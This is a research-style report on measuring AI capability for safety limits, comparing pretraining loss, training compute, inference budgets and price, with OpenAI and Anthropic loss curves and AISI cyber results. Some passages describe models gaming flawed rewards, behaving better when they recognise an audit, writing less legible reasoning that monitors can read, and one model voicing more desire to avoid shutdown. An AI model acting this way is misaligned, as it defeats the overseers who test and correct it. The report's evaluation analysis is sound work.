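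When evaluators use training compute to decide which models to test, underestimating a model is more dangerous than overestimating it. If a model trained with very high compute turns out to be mediocre, they have only done some unnecessary testing. But a low-compute model may have benefited from better algorithms, a stronger teacher model or heavy post-training, and evaluators who skip it because of its compute could miss a dangerous capability.

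## Is pretraining loss a better axis than compute?

Plotting capabilities against pretraining loss would correct some of the errors that come from plotting them against compute. When a developer finds a better network design or cleaner text, its next model predicts text better with the same compute, so the model's position changes on a loss axis but not on a compute axis. Model size, amount of text and training method all affect the loss, and an analyst can read the loss without knowing any of these. According to 机器之心, even Kaplan, who opposes a limit based on loss alone, thinks loss reflects a model's capability far better than total training compute does.

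Developers often report loss as log-perplexity, which is the same quantity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" as an example. If a model gives "chocolate" a probability of 25% after the first three words, its loss on that token is −ln 0.25, or 1.39. At 50%, the loss is 0.69. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss, and it equals the number of equally likely tokens that would leave the model just as uncertain.

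### Evidence from controlled series

A large model partway through training can have the same loss as a small model that has finished, so researchers can compare saved copies of both to separate the effect of loss from the effect of size. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (Xia et al., 2022) made this comparison with Meta's OPT models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. At equal perplexity, models of different sizes were improving on much the same tokens. Perplexity also strongly predicted their results on 74 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench, regardless of size. It was a better guide to the models' behaviour than parameter count or training compute.

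"Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective", a 2024 paper by Du and colleagues, reached a similar result with models that differed in both size and amount of training text. Models with the same loss performed equally well on a range of tasks. On some tasks, scores stayed at the level of random guessing until the loss fell below a certain value, then began to rise. This happened even with scoring rules that gave partial credit, so strict scoring does not explain every sudden jump. If a dangerous capability has such a threshold, a model with loss just above it could fail every test of that capability, while a successor with slightly lower loss passes some.

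Both studies held many factors constant. Du and colleagues used the same training text, tokenizer and network design for all their models, and tested them without heavy reinforcement learning. Released models from competing companies share none of these things. The experiments therefore support using loss as a predictor within one series of pretrained models, a much narrower use than OpenAI proposed in November 2026.

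### OpenAI's curve and the "common limits"

On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published figures that AI companies usually keep secret. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the loss (log-perplexity) before post-training of 13 models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra and an unreleased internal model. OpenAI measured the loss on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. The loss was about 0.904 for GPT-4o (2024), 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for the internal model.

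Pachocki's argument rests on the link between prediction and compression. A model that predicts a text well can store it in less space, because a token it gives a probability of one half takes one bit to record and a token it gives a probability of one eighth takes three. Pachocki sees pretraining as training a compressor, and most other AI methods as ways to use the resulting intelligence. If surprising new abilities come mainly from better compression, developers should watch the loss to know when to expect them.

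According to 机器之心, Pachocki sees several practical advantages in pretraining loss. It summarises broad ability in one number and does not saturate as quickly as an ordinary benchmark. It may give warning of abilities nobody has thought to test. A developer can also measure it before starting reinforcement learning, which may carry risks of its own.

Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" once log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's test, but admits not knowing what they will be. That is a perplexity of about 2, which means the model would be about as uncertain over a typical token of OpenAI's code as over a coin toss. GPT-4o's perplexity is 2.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra's is 2.1. In Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky adds that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which values on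 the chart. Evaluators can therefore use the loss as a sign that new capabilities may be coming, but they can't tell from it whether to prepare for hacking, biology or neither.

*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the full paragraph that proposes the limits. Developers would agree on limits based on "perplexity and other measurements" and commit not to cross each one until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of having people or other models check the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Pachocki expects current ways of checking a model's intentions to become less reliable in the same range of loss, because models will be better at recognising when someone is testing or training them.

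### Loss per token and loss per byte

Loss per token is not comparable across tokenizers, so it doesn't work as a common limit for different labs. Davidmanheim pointed out on the day of the proposal that Anthropic's tokenizer cuts text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which makes each token easier to predict. A limit on loss per token would therefore stop Anthropic at a lower level of capability than OpenAI.

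Suppose two models predict the same 1,000-byte passage of code equally well, each with a total loss of 225. Model A's tokenizer splits the passage into 250 tokens, and model B's splits it into 400.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss | 225 | 225 |
| Tokens | 250 | 400 |
| Loss per token | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| Loss per byte | 0.225 | 0.225 |

Model B's loss per token is more than a third lower, although it is no better at predicting the passage. Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes removes the difference, because both models predict the same 1,000 bytes however they tokenize them. Dividing again by ln 2 converts the result to bits, about 0.32 per byte. Three OpenAI employees, Yo Shavit, Boaz Barak and Joshua Achiam, replied to critics that such an adjustment is not hard and that Pachocki had not proposed a specific rule. They are right that adjusting for the tokenizer,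 at least, is not hard.

But the adjustment only works if both models are tested on the same text. OpenAI and Anthropic each test on their own code, and neither is likely to share it with a competitor. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has a loss of 0.237, less than a third of GPT-6.2 Astra's. For tokenizers alone to explain that, Anthropic's tokenizer would have to split the same code into more than three times as many tokens. Most of the gap probably comes from differences in the code or in how the two companies calculate loss. A shared test text would solve this, but it would have to stay secret, since a developer that trained on it could lower its model's loss without improving the model.

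The choice of text also determines which abilities the measure covers. O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, objects that compressing a sample of text well has no clean relation to risk, autonomy or tool misuse. OpenAI's sample is at least relevant to hacking, which depends on understanding software, but it is much less relevant to biological weapons. The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on data filtered to remove text about biological threats would probably have almost the same loss on code as the unfiltered model. Loss on a sample of virology papers might distinguish them, but it would no longer measure general intelligence, which is what Pachocki wants to measure.

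### Why did the loss fall faster in 2026?

Two days after Pachocki's post, METR published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis of OpenAI's figures. It plots log-perplexity against release date and fits two joined straight lines, leaving OpenAI's internal model out of the fit. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend make the recent fall four to ten times as fast as the earlier one, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report.

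The two slopes give very different forecasts. Starting from the internal model's 0.732 in November 2026, the faster slope reaches the top of Pachocki's range in two and a half months and the bottom in four. The slower slope takes almost a year and a half to reach the top. The faster slope is based on only nine months of releases, and how useful it is for forecasting depends on what caused it.

The pseudonymous forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks most of the change was a delayed catch-up. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved its problems and could apply two years of accumulated research with more compute. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model known as Spud as two years of research coming to fruition together. Spud dates from about March 2026, close to METR's break. gw does not claim to be certain, but considers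 this the leading explanation and criticises METR for leaving it out. If gw is right, the steep line should flatten once OpenAI has used up the backlog, and extending it into 2027 would be a mistake.

The earlier part of OpenAI's curve fits this account. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.2's loss was little different from that of GPT-4, released almost three years earlier. Apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress in those years therefore came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning models. But a long flat stretch followed by a fall does not show how soon the fall will end. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Pachocki thinks another burst of discoveries about how to train models could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them. On that view, a new acceleration could immediately follow the catch-up.

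The shape of the curve could also be partly an artefact, as the philosopher Toby Ord has warned. OpenAI acknowledges that its test sample is small. It also changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, increasing the number of possible tokens from about 100,000 to about 200,000, and the chart may not correct for this. A larger vocabulary usually splits text into fewer tokens, which raises the loss per token. If the new tokenizer used 5% fewer tokens for the same code, GPT-4o's loss would be about 0.045 higher than under the old one, enough to hide two years of improvement at the pre-2026 rate. This error would make the earlier line too flat and exaggerate the speed-up, but a tokenizer change in 2024 could not cause a fall in 2026. Mowshowitz doubts that the shape is an artefact, and the size of the fall supports that view.

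Equal falls in loss don't represent equal progress either, because each further reduction of 0.01 takes a larger multiple of compute. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' loss law, the fall in loss on OpenAI's code from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra would be equivalent to using about three times as much compute if none of that loss were unavoidable, and about 17 times as much if 0.5 of it were. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training FLOP, which would help outsiders distinguish the effects of larger training runs from those of better methods.

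OpenAI's loss and the capability indices have changed pace at different times. In 2026 the loss began to fall much faster, but neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own index sped up. In 2024 the slope of the Epoch index roughly doubled while the loss stayed nearly flat. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous writer's forum thread begun in 2024, argues that this earlier speed-up was specific to OpenAI and came with its reasoning models, and that Anthropic had a similar one in late 2025.

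On 5 December, METR's Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggested a reason, which Techkoll summarises. Models differ in how well they predict text and in how much they benefit from producing more tokens, for example by reasoning for longer. The indices let models use extra tokens freely, so progress in using them raises scores even when loss hardly changes. If OpenAI's gains came mostly from this skill in 2024 and mostly from pretraining in 2026, the index could keep rising steadily while the loss curve bent. METR presents this as a hypothesis in a note that received less review than its usual reports.

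### Anthropic's curve and the missing reinforcement learning

Kaplan replied to Pachocki on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. According to 机器之心's account of the post, loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1, in March 2023, to 0.250 for Mythos Preview, in April 2026, and 0.237 for Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. Three unreleased models had losses of 0.238 in August, 0.231 in September and 0.225 in November. The November model is the strongest that Anthropic uses internally.

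Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026. It fell by about 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, then at a rate of 0.043 a year from Mythos Preview to the November internal model. The comparison probably exaggerates the change, because the internal model was unreleased, while the other two were public by the dates given. Splitting the period at Mythos Preview could also hide a drop that came with that model. METR likewise thinks the decline in Anthropic's loss sped up in 2026, though less clearly than the decline in OpenAI's, perhaps partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was flat.

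According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's post, only the slopes of the two companies' curves are comparable. But the slopes also depend on the tokenizer, since one that halves the loss per token also halves its yearly fall. Percentage changes avoid that problem. OpenAI's loss fell by 16% from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic's fell by 15% over almost the same period, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Fable 5.2. That similarity is hard to see in the raw numbers. The unavoidable part of the loss may differ between the two samples of code, however, which would make the percentages less comparable.

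Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. The first is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. The table pairs the loss of several models with their scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index, as 机器之心 and oaoage report them.

| Model | Pretraining loss (each company's own code) | AECI |
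|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The three Sonnet models have almost the same loss but their scores differ by 10 points, and those of GPT-4o and o3 differ by 22. A loss limit of 0.89 on OpenAI's scale would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. Ranking models by training compute would probably misplace GPT-4.5 in the same way, since it was an unusually large model. But a full count of training compute includes reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss leaves out.

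Anthropic's newer figures are more favorable to loss. Across the seven models from June to November 2026 for which 机器之心 gives both loss and AECI, AECI rises by about 5.6 points for each 0.01 fall in loss, with a correlation of −0.95. The correlation is partly due to both measures improving over time. Some models also depart from the trend. The internal model from August has a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but scores 1.6 points lower, and Fable 5.1 scores almost 5 points higher than Fable 5 with a loss only 0.002 lower. Loss seems to rank models well when they differ widely in pretraining and their developer's post-training is changing slowly, but badly when the developer introduces a new post-training method.

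AECI measures general ability, not dangerous skills in particular. Many hacking tasks suit reinforcement learning, so pretraining loss could track cyberattack capability less closely than these scores suggest.

### Loss as a limit

The second drawback Kaplan raises is that a developer could make its loss look worse while sacrificing almost nothing. Developers usually make smaller adjustments to the parameters towards the end of pretraining, which lowers the loss. A developer could change that schedule, add a second training objective, or let the format of the test text drift away from what the model had learned. According to 机器之心, Kaplan argues that such changes need not weaken the finished model after reinforcement learning. Customers don't pay for a low pretraining loss, so they wouldn't complain. To get a worse score on a capability index, a developer would have to sell a worse product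 or lie about it, and auditors could catch a lie more easily than these changes to pretraining.

Once a limit on loss applied, a developer would have less reason to choose the methods that give the lowest measured loss, even if it did not intend to deceive anyone. Compute is easier for outsiders to check than loss, which the developer measures by running a test on its own model.

Davidmanheim nevertheless thinks that developers would find pretraining loss harder to distort than most other plausible measures, unless they deliberately sabotaged a model's performance on a known test set. The disagreement depends partly on whether a developer wants to look more or less advanced. Looking more advanced requires lowering the loss, which is difficult. A developer facing a limit would want to look less advanced, and it could easily raise its loss.

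The third drawback is that developers could work around a rule that capped pretraining. They could take a smaller, cheaper pretrained model and apply far more reinforcement learning to it, or even move ordinary next-token prediction into the later stage, where the limit would not count it. Lorica notes a further problem in Anthropic's post, that companies could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train.

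Kaplan considers heavy reinforcement learning the more dangerous route. Anthropic runs thousands of training environments, each of which rewards a model for completing a task. A mistake in one reward can teach the model to maximise that reward instead of doing what its developers want. 机器之心 reports that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan also gives results from automated audits of four models that entered post-training together, where a lower score means less misaligned behaviour. Haiku 5.5, the smallest, scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79, and Fable 5.2, the largest, scored 2.67.

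Kaplan acknowledges that this evidence is preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better because it recognised the audit. The comparison suggests that stronger pretrained models are easier to align, but it varies the pretrained model and not the amount of reinforcement learning, so it does not measure how much worse a small model behaves after more reinforcement learning.

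There is also evidence for the opposite worry. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can complete more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves monitors with less to read. It also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had become somewhat less legible. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning when asked to. Kaplan answers that better pretraining will also improve the models used as monitors, and that capping pretraining while leaving reinforcement learning unrestricted is the greater risk. But Pachocki's proposal refers to "other measurements", so it may restrict reinforcement learning too, and Kaplan's third objection applies fully only to a limit on loss alone.

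Instead of a single limit, Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and also track overall capability after post-training, which an index such as Epoch's could measure, a model's ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research and how far people remain involved in it. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, with access similar to an employee's, and test unreleased models. OpenAI and Anthropic have both committed to admitting such evaluators. Kaplan also supports an idea from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that a company should wait some days after training a new frontier model before using it for research on AI capabilities.

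Defenders of loss mostly argue that it is better than compute, not that it is perfect. A METR staff member quoted by Mowshowitz was unsure that perplexity was the right basis for limits, but thought it much better than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural measure to track and set limits on. Mowshowitz accepts that it leaves out at least half of what matters and varies between model families. He would start by having every company publish its own perplexity curve, because changes within a family are informative even when levels are not comparable between families.

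Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, rejects limits on what a trained model can do, whichever measure is used to set them, because researchers would keep finding better algorithms while the limit held. Whoever ended the pause or stole the methods could then use all those improvements at once. Stein-Perlman would rather cap the compute available to developers or delay their use of new models. The delay resembles Amodei's waiting period, which doesn't depend on a loss figure.

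## What changes when inference compute is the axis?

A trained model is a single point when capability is plotted against parameters, training compute or pretraining loss, but a curve when it is plotted against inference compute, because the user decides how long the model can work. A test with a fixed token budget measures one point on that curve. Two models that score almost the same with a small budget can score very differently with a large one.

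### Ways to spend more compute

The simplest way to use more inference compute is to let a model write more before it answers. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) calls this sequential scaling. The model can reason through more steps, or draft an answer and revise it. An agent can take more actions, such as running a command, reading the error message and trying something else.

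In parallel scaling, the model attempts the same task several times and someone or something selects a result. The selector can be a majority vote, a set of software tests or a second model, like the one that picked the most persuasive of 12 replies in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

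1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 5% chance of success on each independent attempt, ten attempts give a 40% chance of at least one success, and 50 attempts give 92%. The extra attempts are only useful if the person or program choosing among them can recognise a success. If the model lacks a skill the task requires, its chance of success stays at zero however many attempts it makes.

A user can also combine the two methods by running many copies of a model as agents that work on different parts of a problem and pass results to each other. The compute is then the total across all the copies, even if the work finishes quickly.

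Each extra token tends to raise the success rate less than the one before. In hacking tests, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that every doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of points, which gives a straight line on a logarithmic axis. The varying length of the tasks probably explains much of this. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares the fewest tokens used in a successful run on each of 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks with the time a skilled person would need. Very roughly, tasks that take a person a minute took thousands of tokens, hour-long tasks took millions and week-long tasks would take billions. If a test has about as many tasks between one and two hours long as between two and four, each doubling of the budget makes a similar number of additional tasks solvable.

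Tokens are only an approximate measure of inference compute, since each one takes more FLOP in a model with more active parameters. The budgets in these tests also count text that an agent rereads at every turn, which can take much less compute than new text if the system has stored its earlier calculations.

### What larger token budgets reveal

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues measured these curves on seven sets of tasks in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). They ran three generations of models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five public benchmarks. They added AISI's earlier results for ten models on 71 short hacking tasks and for five models on "The Last Ones", the simulated company network.

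On the public benchmarks, every model made ten runs at each task. In five runs it could submit answers repeatedly without feedback, and in the other five it received a score after each submission. When a run exceeded the model's context window, the model summarised the earlier part and continued. A run ended early if the model kept giving the same answer.

The table compares the largest budget that published tests typically allow with the larger budget in the study. The gains are averages over the six models, and the last column shows each gain divided by the increase in log budget.

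| Benchmark | What it tests | Typical budget (tokens) | Study's budget (tokens) | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | Work at a computer's command line | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes to real software | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| FrontierMath | Expert-level mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
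| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many subjects | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that the two software benchmarks have little room for improvement beyond typical budgets. The last column suggests that this holds for SWE-Bench Pro but not for TerminalBench. Scores on TerminalBench rose only 1.3 points because the study raised its budget by little more than a third. Its gain per tenfold increase in budget is close to FrontierMath's, though the study used just 12 FrontierMath tasks and gains on them varied widely between models.

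Typical token limits also vary widely. Published limits work out to about 0.9 million to 7.3 million tokens on TerminalBench and 0.5 million to 16 million on SWE-Bench Pro. According to AISI's summary of the same research, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on these two benchmarks by about 25%. A test at the low end of the typical range can therefore miss much more capability than the table suggests.

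A curve counts as flat if it rises by less than one point per tenfold increase in tokens at the end of the range, or by less than 0.3 points over the last doubling. By that standard, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, and all ten were still improving on the short hacking tasks at 50 million. On HealthBench, every model levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. On FrontierMath, Opus 4 and GPT-5 levelled off early, while most of their successors kept improving. On Humanity's Last Exam, five of the six models levelled off before 5 million tokens when they received no feedback, but none did so within the usual 64,000.

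Newer models did better mostly because they solved harder tasks and solved them more consistently. They solved a larger share of tasks on all five public benchmarks and on the short hacking tasks. They also used fewer tokens per solution on four of these six sets. Measurements at a small fixed budget miss part of this progress, since hard tasks tend to need long runs.

Feedback made a large difference on some benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points when the model learned whether each answer was right and 9 when it did not. Hacking tasks often provide this kind of feedback naturally, while laboratory work provides it more slowly.

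Dividing the same total budget among ten shorter runs raised the average score on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%, and on HealthBench from 50% to 78%. A task counted as solved if any run succeeded, so these scores apply only when someone can tell which run that was. The gain was only 3 points on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, where a run needs many steps to make progress. On FrontierMath, three of the newer models did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. "Inference compute" is therefore not a single well-defined axis, because a million tokens can produce a different score in one run than when split across ten.

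### Cyberattack scores at different budgets

Until late 2025, giving a model more tokens for a hacking task raised the cost but did little to improve results, because models lost track of what they had done or failed to recover from mistakes. In March 2026, AISI and the security company Irregular reported that newer models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers usually allowed. About 8% of AISI's tasks were unsolved after 10 million tokens but solved within 50 million.

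AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. A tester who stopped at 2 million would see a model that almost always fails. But because the pattern is logarithmic, further gains take far more tokens. If using 25 times as many tokens adds 25 percentage points, reaching 55% would take 1.25 billion tokens.

The token budget also affects the apparent speed of progress over time. AISI estimates time horizons for hacking at an 80% success rate. For the best models in *More compute, more capability*, the horizon was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour estimate is less certain because the longest task in AISI's set takes about 12 hours.

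Among models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. In February 2026, AISI had estimated from tests at 2.5 million tokens that the horizon was doubling every 4.7 months, or growing about sixfold a year. If the 60% difference applied to that whole period, the same models and release dates would give a doubling time of 2.9 months at 50 million tokens, or about seventeenfold growth a year.

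AISI kept the smaller limit because the newest models fail too rarely without it to estimate a horizon, according to its paper *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The limit keeps old and new models comparable but understates what all of them can do, and it probably understates the newest ones most. Even at 2.5 million tokens, Anthropic's Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt.

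Scores on "The Last Ones" are further from the maximum. No model that AISI tested completed the attack with less than 30 million tokens. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that, with 100 million tokens, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of its ten attempts, and its performance was still improving at the 100-million-token limit.

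AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished six out of ten attempts with the same budget. It also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial network that the first version had failed to complete, in three out of ten attempts. McFadyen and colleagues found that this newer version's curve did level off before 100 million tokens, at a high average score, while the curve for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest model in their comparison, levelled off at a low one. A plateau can mean that a model has run out of ability or that it has little of the test left to complete, so interpreting a plateau requires knowing the score at which it occurs.

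By December 2026, AISI had moved on to Zero Energy, a network with stronger security and no attack route planted by its builders. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models, with their safeguards switched off, broke in on every completed run, while an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did.

### Trading training compute for inference compute

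If training compute and inference compute both raise a score, a user can make up for less of one with more of the other. A weighted sum of logarithms is a simple way to write this:

S = a × log₁₀ T + b × log₁₀ I

Here *T* is training compute, *I* is inference compute per task, and *a* and *b* are the points gained from a tenfold increase in *T* and *I*, respectively. A model with a tenth of the training compute scores *a* points lower. To make up the difference, its user has to multiply inference compute by 10^(*a*/*b*), which is the exchange rate.

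"Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games" (Jones, 2021) measured such a rate in programs that play the board game Hex. The programs learned by playing against themselves and searched through possible continuations before each move. A program with ten times the training needed only about a fifteenth of the search to play equally well, which puts a/b at about 1.2. Hex has fixed rules and a clear winner, so language models would not necessarily behave the same way.

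Villalobos and Atkinson of Epoch AI estimated that, for language models, using 10 to 100 times as much inference compute could save roughly a factor of ten in training compute. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, checked this estimate against public benchmark results. Models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens to score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, while those trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million. These token counts differ by a factor of 14, or 1.2 orders of magnitude, though Ruiloba Portilla reports 1.4 orders of magnitude, a factor of 25. Both figures are within Epoch AI's range.

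The exchange may be more favourable in FLOP than in tokens, because a smaller model uses less compute per token. If developers scale parameters and training text together, a model with a tenth of the training compute has a little under a third of the parameters. Fourteen times the tokens would then take about 4.5 times the FLOP. The comparison is rough because it averages the best scores of models from different developers and dates, which differ in much more than compute.

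In a hypothetical example, a large model has ten times the training compute of a small one. Each tenfold increase in training compute adds 12 points, and each tenfold increase in inference tokens adds 10. The small model therefore needs about 16 times (10^1.2) as many tokens to match the large one. It stops improving at 5 million tokens, so tokens beyond that can't make up for its smaller training compute.

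| Token budget | Small model's score | Large model's score |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 50 | 62 |
| 1 million | 60 | 72 |
| 1.6 million | 62 | 74 |
| 5 million | 67 | 79 |
| 16 million | 67 | 84 |

With 1.6 million tokens, the small model matches the large model's score at 100,000. The formula predicts that 16 million tokens would let it match the large model's score of 72 at 1 million, but the small model has already levelled off at 67, so more tokens won't raise its score to 72. Someone who can pay for enough tokens could therefore use either model for a dangerous task that requires a score of 65, but only the large model for one that requires 70.

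GLM-5.2's stall at step 11 of "The Last Ones" looks much like this, since until then it had kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6.

The exchange rate also varies by task. OpenAI released two open models on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, and the larger used nine times the training compute. According to Ruiloba Portilla, the larger model scored higher at every budget. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it also gained about five times as much from each extra token. On tau2-bench, which tests customer service agents, the smaller model gained more per token. Extra tokens generally helped the larger model more on the harder benchmarks, so catching up may be hardest for a small model on the demanding tasks that matter most for severe harm.

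Researchers disagree about whether newer models gain more from each additional token. Ruiloba Portilla found no consistent trend in the slope of the curves, although newer models started higher and kept improving up to larger budgets. AISI found that newer models did gain more. The choice of tasks may explain the difference. Ruiloba Portilla's data on this point came mostly from question-and-answer tests. McFadyen and colleagues also found almost no trend in slope on Humanity's Last Exam or HealthBench, but they found a strong trend on the hacking tasks, where a model can act, get feedback and try again.

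Inference compute can also produce training data through a kind of distillation. A teacher model works on problems at great length, and a student, a new model of the same size, learns to reach the best solutions more directly. Ruiloba Portilla credits this argument to the philosopher Toby Ord and considers it a more serious challenge to training-compute thresholds than using extra tokens when running a model. The student would need fewer tokens than the teacher for the same result, and as with other distillation, its training-compute total might leave out the teacher's compute.

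### When longer reasoning lowers the score

More reasoning can also make a model worse. "Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute" (Gema et al., 2025) describes tasks on which accuracy fell as models reasoned for longer. Some were easy counting questions with irrelevant details added. Others required a prediction from data that included a misleading clue, or a deduction that satisfied many conditions at once. With more reasoning, Claude models became more distracted by the irrelevant details. OpenAI's reasoning models were less susceptible to these details but more often treated a question as a familiar problem that it only resembled.

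Gema and colleagues also asked models about topics such as being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 expressed more desire to keep running when it reasoned for longer. These questionnaire answers are weak evidence of what a model would do if it could prevent a shutdown, but they show that a model's stated preferences, as well as its skills, can depend on the token budget.

The rising curves from AISI's research do not contradict these results, because McFadyen and colleagues count a run as solved from its first correct submission, even if the model later changes its answer. A curve calculated this way can flatten but never fall. When they counted only the first or the last submission in the runs without feedback, scores dropped on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. On SWE-Bench Pro, models kept their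 correct answers and scores did not change.

Whether to score a run by its best result or its final answer depends on the danger. A hacker needs to get in only once and will know when it happens, so the best result is a fair measure. A novice who asks for help with a biological procedure may be unable to tell a good answer from a bad one that follows it, so the final answer is the better measure, and more tokens may not improve it.

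### Gains that leave the base model unchanged

Extra inference compute is one of several ways to get more out of a model without retraining it. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, calls these "non-model gains" and distinguishes three kinds. Inference gains come from using more compute when the model is run. Systems gains come from what someone builds around a model, such as tools, elaborate prompts, teams of agents or fine-tuning for a narrow purpose. Asset gains come from resources that the developer and its testers lack, such as classified data or specialised hardware.

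Small or cheap models have sometimes caught up with stronger ones through inference gains alone. Goemans and colleagues cite a 4-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3 that matched OpenAI's o3-mini by repeatedly combining its own candidate answers. They also report that DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens, though they consider Gemini 3 the better model overall.

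Big Sleep is an example of a systems gain. Google built it by giving a language model a debugger and a tool for browsing code, and it became the first such agent to find a previously unknown flaw in real software. In 2025, a state-sponsored group in China built a complex system around Anthropic's Claude Code. Once the design of such a system is public, others can easily copy it, and a developer cannot foresee every design before releasing a model.

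Asset gains are the hardest to measure, because the people who hold the assets rarely let outsiders test with them. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pretraining compute would have. A government with secret data on pathogens might therefore get far more from a model than the developer's tests suggest, but few others could do the same.

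Goemans and colleagues define non-model gains as independent of advances in the base model, but their account suggests that the two are closely linked. Models gained little from extra inference compute until developers trained them with reinforcement learning. Simple tools add less as models improve, while complex systems of agents can add more. A chart with the base model on one axis and everything else on another would therefore leave out the interaction between them. They suggest adding to tests of the model itself, not abandoning them.

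It also describes how many developers now try to work out what someone with given resources could get from a model in a given time, rather than the most the model could ever do, which has become too hard to establish. An attacker's resources include skill and access, but money is the easiest to chart.

### Capability per dollar

Plotting capability against price puts large and small models, long and short runs, and single agents and teams on the same scale. Price is also closer than FLOP or tokens to the choice an attacker faces. AISI estimated that, at developers' advertised prices in mid-2026, a run of 100 million tokens on "The Last Ones" cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These runs all sit at the same point on a token axis, although the most expensive costs 71 times as much as the least expensive.

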